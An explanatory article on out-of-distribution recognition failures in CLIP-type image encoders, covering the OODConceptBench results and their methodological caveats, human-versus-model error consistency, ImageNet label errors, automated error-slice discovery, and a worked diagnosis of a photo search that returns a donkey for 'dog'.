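*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) presented OODConceptBench, which covers much more than household objects. It contains 560 short phrases, 80 in each of seven categories. The researchers gathered pictures for each phrase by web search or with an image generator, and filtered them into a full set of 30,752 pictures and a harder subset of 14,285. They tested 37 CLIP-type models from 2021 to 2025. The table shows the average share of pictures in which the models recognised the intended concept.

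| Category | Full set | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|
| Things that change over time | 42.9% | 30.9% |
| Fine-grained differences and textures | 57.4% | 24.6% |
| Unusual surroundings | 67.5% | 42.6% |
| Unusual viewpoint or scale | 67.5% | 47.2% |
| Culture-specific things | 69.9% | 38.9% |
| Text that conflicts with the picture | 79.0% | 53.5% |
| Synthetic or fictional things | 84.1% | 68.9% |

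All 37 models did worse on the harder subset. A large EVA-CLIP model did best on both sets, scoring 79.8% on the full set and 59.6% on the harder subset.

#### What counts as recognised

A model m recognised a concept if the cosine similarity between the picture and "a photo of [concept]" exceeded a threshold τ(m); it didn't have to pick the right phrase from a list. To set the threshold, the researchers took 2,000 background images from four standard collections, including handwritten digits and pet photos. For each image, they found the highest similarity to any of the 553 phrases that have pictures in the full set. They set τ(m) to the 1,901st smallest of these 2,000 values, so only about 5% of such background images exceed it for any phrase.

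This makes models with different score ranges comparable, but it doesn't measure how well a search would work. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a photo of eggnog has a similarity of 0.28 to "eggnog". The test counts this as a failure, yet a search for "eggnog" would show the photo first if nothing else in the library scored higher. An eggnog photo with a similarity of 0.33 would pass the test, even if a hundred photos of milk scored higher and appeared before it in the results.

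The results also depend on the choice of background images. The weakest model, from a small-scale training run, gave many background images a high similarity to some phrase, so its threshold was 0.58 and it recognised only 1.3% of the full set. The 512-pixel version of SigLIP 2 scored 69.5% on the full set, compared with 74.3% for the standard version, although Tschannen and colleagues found that higher resolution slightly improved SigLIP 2's accuracy on Dollar Street and GeoDE. The finer detail may have changed how background images scored relative to test pictures without making recognition worse.

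#### Progress by release year

Newer models didn't do steadily better, as the averages show.

| Release year | Models | Full set | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

These groups are too small and too different to show whether the field has stalled. The dip in 2023 comes largely from two models that their makers deliberately trained on little data. Without them, the 2023 averages would be 70.0% and 46.2%, which are much closer to the 2022 averages but still below them. All three models from 2024 belong to one family, and all four from 2025 are versions of SigLIP 2 with a base-size encoder. The best model, from 2023, has a larger encoder. The test includes no models from 2026 and none of the largest encoders, such as the one that scored 88.2% on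 ObjectNet.

Comparisons between related models are easier to interpret. From SigLIP to SigLIP 2, the average rose from 66.6% to 72.5% on the full set and from 44.9% to 52.4% on the harder subset, where all seven categories improved. But both the training method and the data changed, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Overall, the results suggest only that a later release date doesn't guarantee better recognition of unusual concepts.

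#### How an older CLIP chose the hard cases

Luo and colleagues used a small CLIP model from 2021 for all the filtering. The first two filters removed pictures that were close to common or rare reference categories. The third selected the harder subset, pictures whose similarity to their own phrase was below 0.3031.

That rule almost guarantees a poor result for the model that did the selecting. Its recognition threshold was 0.2949, so if the queries were worded the same way in both steps, it could recognise only pictures with similarities between 0.2949 and 0.3031. Its score fell from 60.5% on the full set to 15.0% on the harder subset. All five models from 2021 are versions of OpenAI's CLIP, which probably exaggerates the improvement since then on the harder subset. The gain from 2021 to 2025 was 30 percentage points on that subset, compared with 11 on the full set.

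The other models also did worse on the harder subset, although they weren't involved in selecting it. The pictures must therefore have something in common that makes them difficult for many models, but this may be wrong labels rather than unusual subjects. A web search for a rare object often returns pictures of something else. The researchers checked the downloaded files by hand for technical faults, but they didn't change the labels and relied on the filters to remove noise from the web search. The third filter selects pictures with a low similarity to their labels, so it will usually keep wrongly labelled ones.

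If 5% of the pictures in the full set had wrong labels, that would be about 1,540 pictures. If all of them were in the harder subset, they would make up nearly 11% of it, and a model would be right not to recognise the stated concept in them. The true share of wrong labels is unknown, but people who know the subjects could estimate it well by checking a few hundred random pictures.

Generated pictures make up 52% of the full set and 38% of the harder subset. In the four categories that have both kinds, generated pictures had a higher average similarity to their phrases than web pictures did. An image generator tends to draw what the words suggest, while a real photo may show the object half hidden or from behind. High scores on generated pictures are therefore weak evidence that a search would find the same thing in a private library.

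The boundary of the harder subset is also rather arbitrary. Changing the first filter's threshold by up to 5% produced subsets of between 4,967 and 16,786 pictures. The table of categories is probably more useful than the overall scores. Most models had difficulty with fine-grained differences and things that change over time, and a developer could check whether the same is true with real photos.

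### Do people fail on the same pictures?

When a model fails to recognise an object that people recognise at once, the fault lies with the model or the search. If people can't recognise it either, the pixels may not contain enough information. Comparing accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, because a person and a model can both be right 80% of the time and make completely different mistakes.

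Researchers therefore use error consistency, written κ, which measures whether two observers are right and wrong on the same pictures more often than chance would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 80 of 100 pictures, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If they are both right on 72 pictures and both wrong on 12, observed agreement is 0.84 and κ is 0.5. If they never fail on the same picture, observed agreement is 0.6 and κ is −0.25. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with distorted images, found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people, so their errors overlapped but were quite different.

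*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used pictures with 65 combinations of type and strength of distortion, such as blur or low contrast, and grouped them by how difficult people found them. With moderate distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer. Models trained with both images and text had the most human-like errors across difficulty levels, but none agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. In 11 of the 65 combinations, people did no better than guessing, so a model's failure on those pictures isn't evidence of a weakness.

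*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) is a newer comparison that includes stronger models. It tested 45 models on 80 filled-in silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people from the texture study by Geirhos and colleagues. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these were also as consistent with people as people were with each other. All four were commercial multimodal models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. Among the image encoders, CLIP was about as accurate as people and came close to the human level of consistency, while SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors.

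These rankings are uncertain because they are based on only 80 silhouettes. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated margins of error for such comparisons and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but the measure often can't distinguish one model from another. A silhouette also lacks the colour, surface and background that a photo search can use.

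Some mistakes are ones people would be very unlikely to make. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested multimodal language models on pictures of familiar things with small changes, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models often gave the usual number instead of counting, and their accuracy on the counting questions averaged 17%. The extra stripe was plainly visible, so an unclear image can't explain the mistake. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the background had apparently encouraged the familiar answer.

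Knowing that people make the same error as a model helps with diagnosis. If several people also mistake a blurred donkey for a dog, a developer has little reason to retrain the encoder. A human-like error can still be harmful, as the "gorilla" label showed.

### When the model is right and the label is wrong

The comparison with people assumes that somebody knows the right answer. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) checked that assumption for ImageNet's validation photos, on which researchers have tested models since 2012. Seven trained annotators relabelled the photos, with suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the photos showed objects from more than one category, and that 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One photo labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another,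 labelled as a snake from the Sahara, shows a sidewinder, a very similar snake from North America.

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) sorts ImageNet's label errors into several kinds. Some labels are false, such as "stopwatch" for a digital watch. Some are incomplete, such as only "phone" for a photo of a phone and a lamp. Others name a similar category or use the wrong level of detail, such as "mushroom" for an agaric, which is a kind of mushroom.

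Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how much the labels matter by testing models against new labels for 31,250 of the photos. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and PaliGemma 2, another multimodal model, rose from 37.1% to 47.9%. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90%. The new scoring is also more generous, because naming any one of several objects in a photo counts as correct, as does any answer for the 4.3% of photos that fit no category.

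A narrower comparison avoids that problem by using only the 1,894 photos that had a single correct category and a wrong old label. GPT-4o gave the new label for 38.3% of them and EVA-02 for 26.8%, although EVA-02 was much better overall. EVA-02 may have learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits from the training photos, which would help it on a test whose labels contain the same mistakes.

The new labels also contain errors. When Kisel and colleagues showed annotators difficult photos that GPT-4o had labelled differently, the annotators adopted its label or added it to theirs in about half of the cases and kept their own in the rest. The annotators weren't wildlife experts, and seeing a model's suggestions may have influenced their decisions.

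Volkov and colleagues found that label problems carry over to tests derived from ImageNet, including ObjectNet and CounterAnimal, the collection of animals on unusual backgrounds. The tests are still valid, because a few per cent of bad labels can't explain a drop of 40%, but a difference of one or two points between strong models may not mean much.

### Searching for failures automatically

Nobody can inspect every mistake a model makes on a million photos, so researchers have developed software that looks for error slices, groups of similar pictures on which the model fails unusually often. A typical method takes labelled photos and the model's answers, computes an embedding for each photo, looks for clusters with many errors, and then finds words that describe what the photos in each cluster share. If a model misses 5% of dogs overall but 30% of those in one cluster, and the best description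 of that cluster is "dog with a shaved coat", a developer can check whether shaved coats cause the errors.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) reviews several methods of this kind. Domino, from 2022, looks for groups with similar errors among CLIP embeddings and retrieves matching descriptions. A later method, FACTS, first strengthens a model's biases so that the groups become easier to find. *CB-SLICE* mainly criticises these methods for taking the explanation from an outside model, because that explanation may have little to do with how the tested model reached its answer. Its own method works with models that, unlike ordinary CLIP encoders, compute named concepts as an intermediate step. It can therefore connect a group of errors to concepts that affected the answers.

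A method that uses CLIP to explain CLIP's own failures will also miss those caused by information missing from CLIP's embeddings. For example, if the embeddings don't record whether a poodle is shaved, the shaved poodles won't form a cluster. *GH-ESD* (2025) instead uses a language model to propose possible failure patterns, and a model that takes both images and text to check them against regions of the pictures. This can suggest causes that no cluster reveals, but only if the language model proposes them and the second model can detect them.

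*FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that clusters are often hard to interpret and that a fixed collection covers some situations much better than others. If a collection contains only three shaved poodles, no statistical method can reveal much about them. *FailureAtlas* avoids this coverage problem for image generators by requesting new pictures with chosen combinations of features. Photo search developers could likewise take or collect photos that differ in one feature at a time.

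Software can also try to flag individual errors. Lafon and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether CLIP's answer for a photo is wrong. Its input is the photo's embedding, the embedding of the chosen name, and a weighted average of the embeddings of all the candidate names, which helps it detect when another name fits almost as well. It can therefore flag an error even when CLIP's confidence is high. But it needs a list of candidate names and examples of right and wrong answers, which a search for "dog" doesn't provide. It also doesn't explain what caused the error.

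### A donkey among the dogs, and a missing poodle

Suppose a search for "dog" returns a photo of a donkey and misses one of a shaved poodle. Google's first photo search also returned a donkey for "dog". The app shows photos whose similarity to the search term is at least 0.24. Most of the dogs score between 0.27 and 0.31, the donkey 0.25 and the poodle 0.22. At least five explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

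| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Have several people examine the full-size photos | They find a dog beside the donkey, or decide that the "poodle" is a lamb |
| Threshold | List the photos just above and below the cut-off | The right photos rank above the wrong ones, but the cut-off is in the wrong place |
| Weak wording | Reword the query, then search with example images | The poodle ranks much higher |
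| Shortcut | Crop the background | The donkey's score for "dog" falls, or the poodle's rises |
| Rare concept | Train a simple classifier on the embeddings | It can't recognise shaved poodles in new photos |

The easiest check is to look at the photos, because a small terrier behind the donkey's legs would make the result correct. If the labels are right, the threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the donkey ranks above the poodle and no single threshold can fix both errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.21 would bring in the poodle but keep the donkey, and raising it to 0.26 would remove the donkey but still miss the poodle.

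The developer could then change the wording from "dog" to "a poodle with a shaved coat" and compare the photo's rank for each query. The raw scores of two queries aren't comparable, because a longer phrase may raise or lower the scores of all photos. If the poodle moves from 400th to 10th place, the image embedding contains useful information that "dog" didn't match. Searching with a few photos of other shaved poodles tests the same thing without words. If these photos find the poodle but no wording does, the connection between words and images is the likely problem, as it was for "speckled" in the FactorAtlas experiments.

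If the example photos and the missing photo all show a poodle on a grooming table, the search may match the table instead of the poodle. The developer should choose examples with different backgrounds and include photos of grooming tables without dogs in the library. If those dogless photos rank as high as the missing photo, the search is matching the table.

Cropping tests whether the background influenced the result. Suppose the donkey stands on a lawn beside a child holding a lead. If cropping to the animal lowers the score for "dog" from 0.25 to 0.18, the lawn, child or lead probably contributed. But cropping also makes the animal larger and removes other objects, so the improvement on ObjectNet doesn't prove that backgrounds alone caused the networks' errors. A useful control is to cover the donkey and leave everything else. If the picture still scores 0.23 for "dog", the surroundings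 account for much of the match. If the score drops to 0.12 while the cropped donkey still scores 0.25, the encoder is probably responding to something about the animal itself, such as its ears or muzzle.

If neither wording, examples nor cropping helps the poodle, the encoder may not have kept the necessary information. A simple classifier can test this more directly. It calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

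where x is a photo's embedding, p is the estimated probability that the photo shows a shaved poodle, and σ is the sigmoid function, as in SigLIP's loss. Training adjusts only the weights w and the number b. A search with an example image uses every number in the embedding, including those that describe the room. The classifier can give most weight to the few that distinguish a shaved poodle from a lamb, and may therefore succeed where the example search failed.

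The training photos should include look-alikes, and the test photos should show different animals and places from those in training. Otherwise the classifier could learn to recognise one particular dog or garden. The choice of comparison also matters. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, such classifiers distinguished pictures in the full set from ordinary control pictures 88.7% of the time with 30 examples of each kind, and 62.7% of the time with one. The two groups therefore differ, but the difference could be the style of the generated images. The result doesn't show that the embeddings separate one unusual concept from another.

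If a classifier does no better than guessing, even with plenty of varied examples, this suggests that the embedding lacks the distinction, at least in a form that a simple formula can use. Shaved poodles may be rare in the training data, or the encoder may use too few pixels to register a short coat. Counting captions helps to choose between these explanations, but only retraining with more shaved poodles would show which is right. Rarity can also affect the words alone, so that the classifier succeeds but the written query fails, as happened with the withheld zebras.

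The two errors may have different causes. The search may have returned the donkey because it was on a lead, and missed the poodle because its unusual outline matches "dog" poorly. In that case, training the encoder on more donkeys wouldn't help the search find the poodle, and a better query embedding might not remove the donkey from the results.

### One mistake and twenty

Nearly all of these explanations could explain why a single poodle photo is missing from the results. A search that misses 5% of all dog photos will miss some poodles even if their coats make no difference. The photo may have been dark, or the dog may have been half hidden.

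Suppose the developer collects photos of 20 different shaved poodles, and the search misses six. If the true miss rate for these dogs were still 5%, six or more misses would occur only about once in 3,000 such tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Twenty photos of the same dog from one afternoon would be much weaker evidence, because they share the light, the room and the animal.

The pattern still doesn't show that the coat is the cause, since owners may photograph newly shaved dogs in bathrooms or wrapped in towels. A better comparison uses photos of the same 20 dogs in the same places before and after grooming. If the search misses one dog before grooming and six after, and still misses them when the developer crops out the backgrounds, the coat is the most likely cause.

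When software finds a group of photos on which the model does badly, the developer should check the result on new photos of the same kind. If the software examines 3,000 groups, about one can be expected to look this bad by chance, even if the model is equally accurate on all of them.
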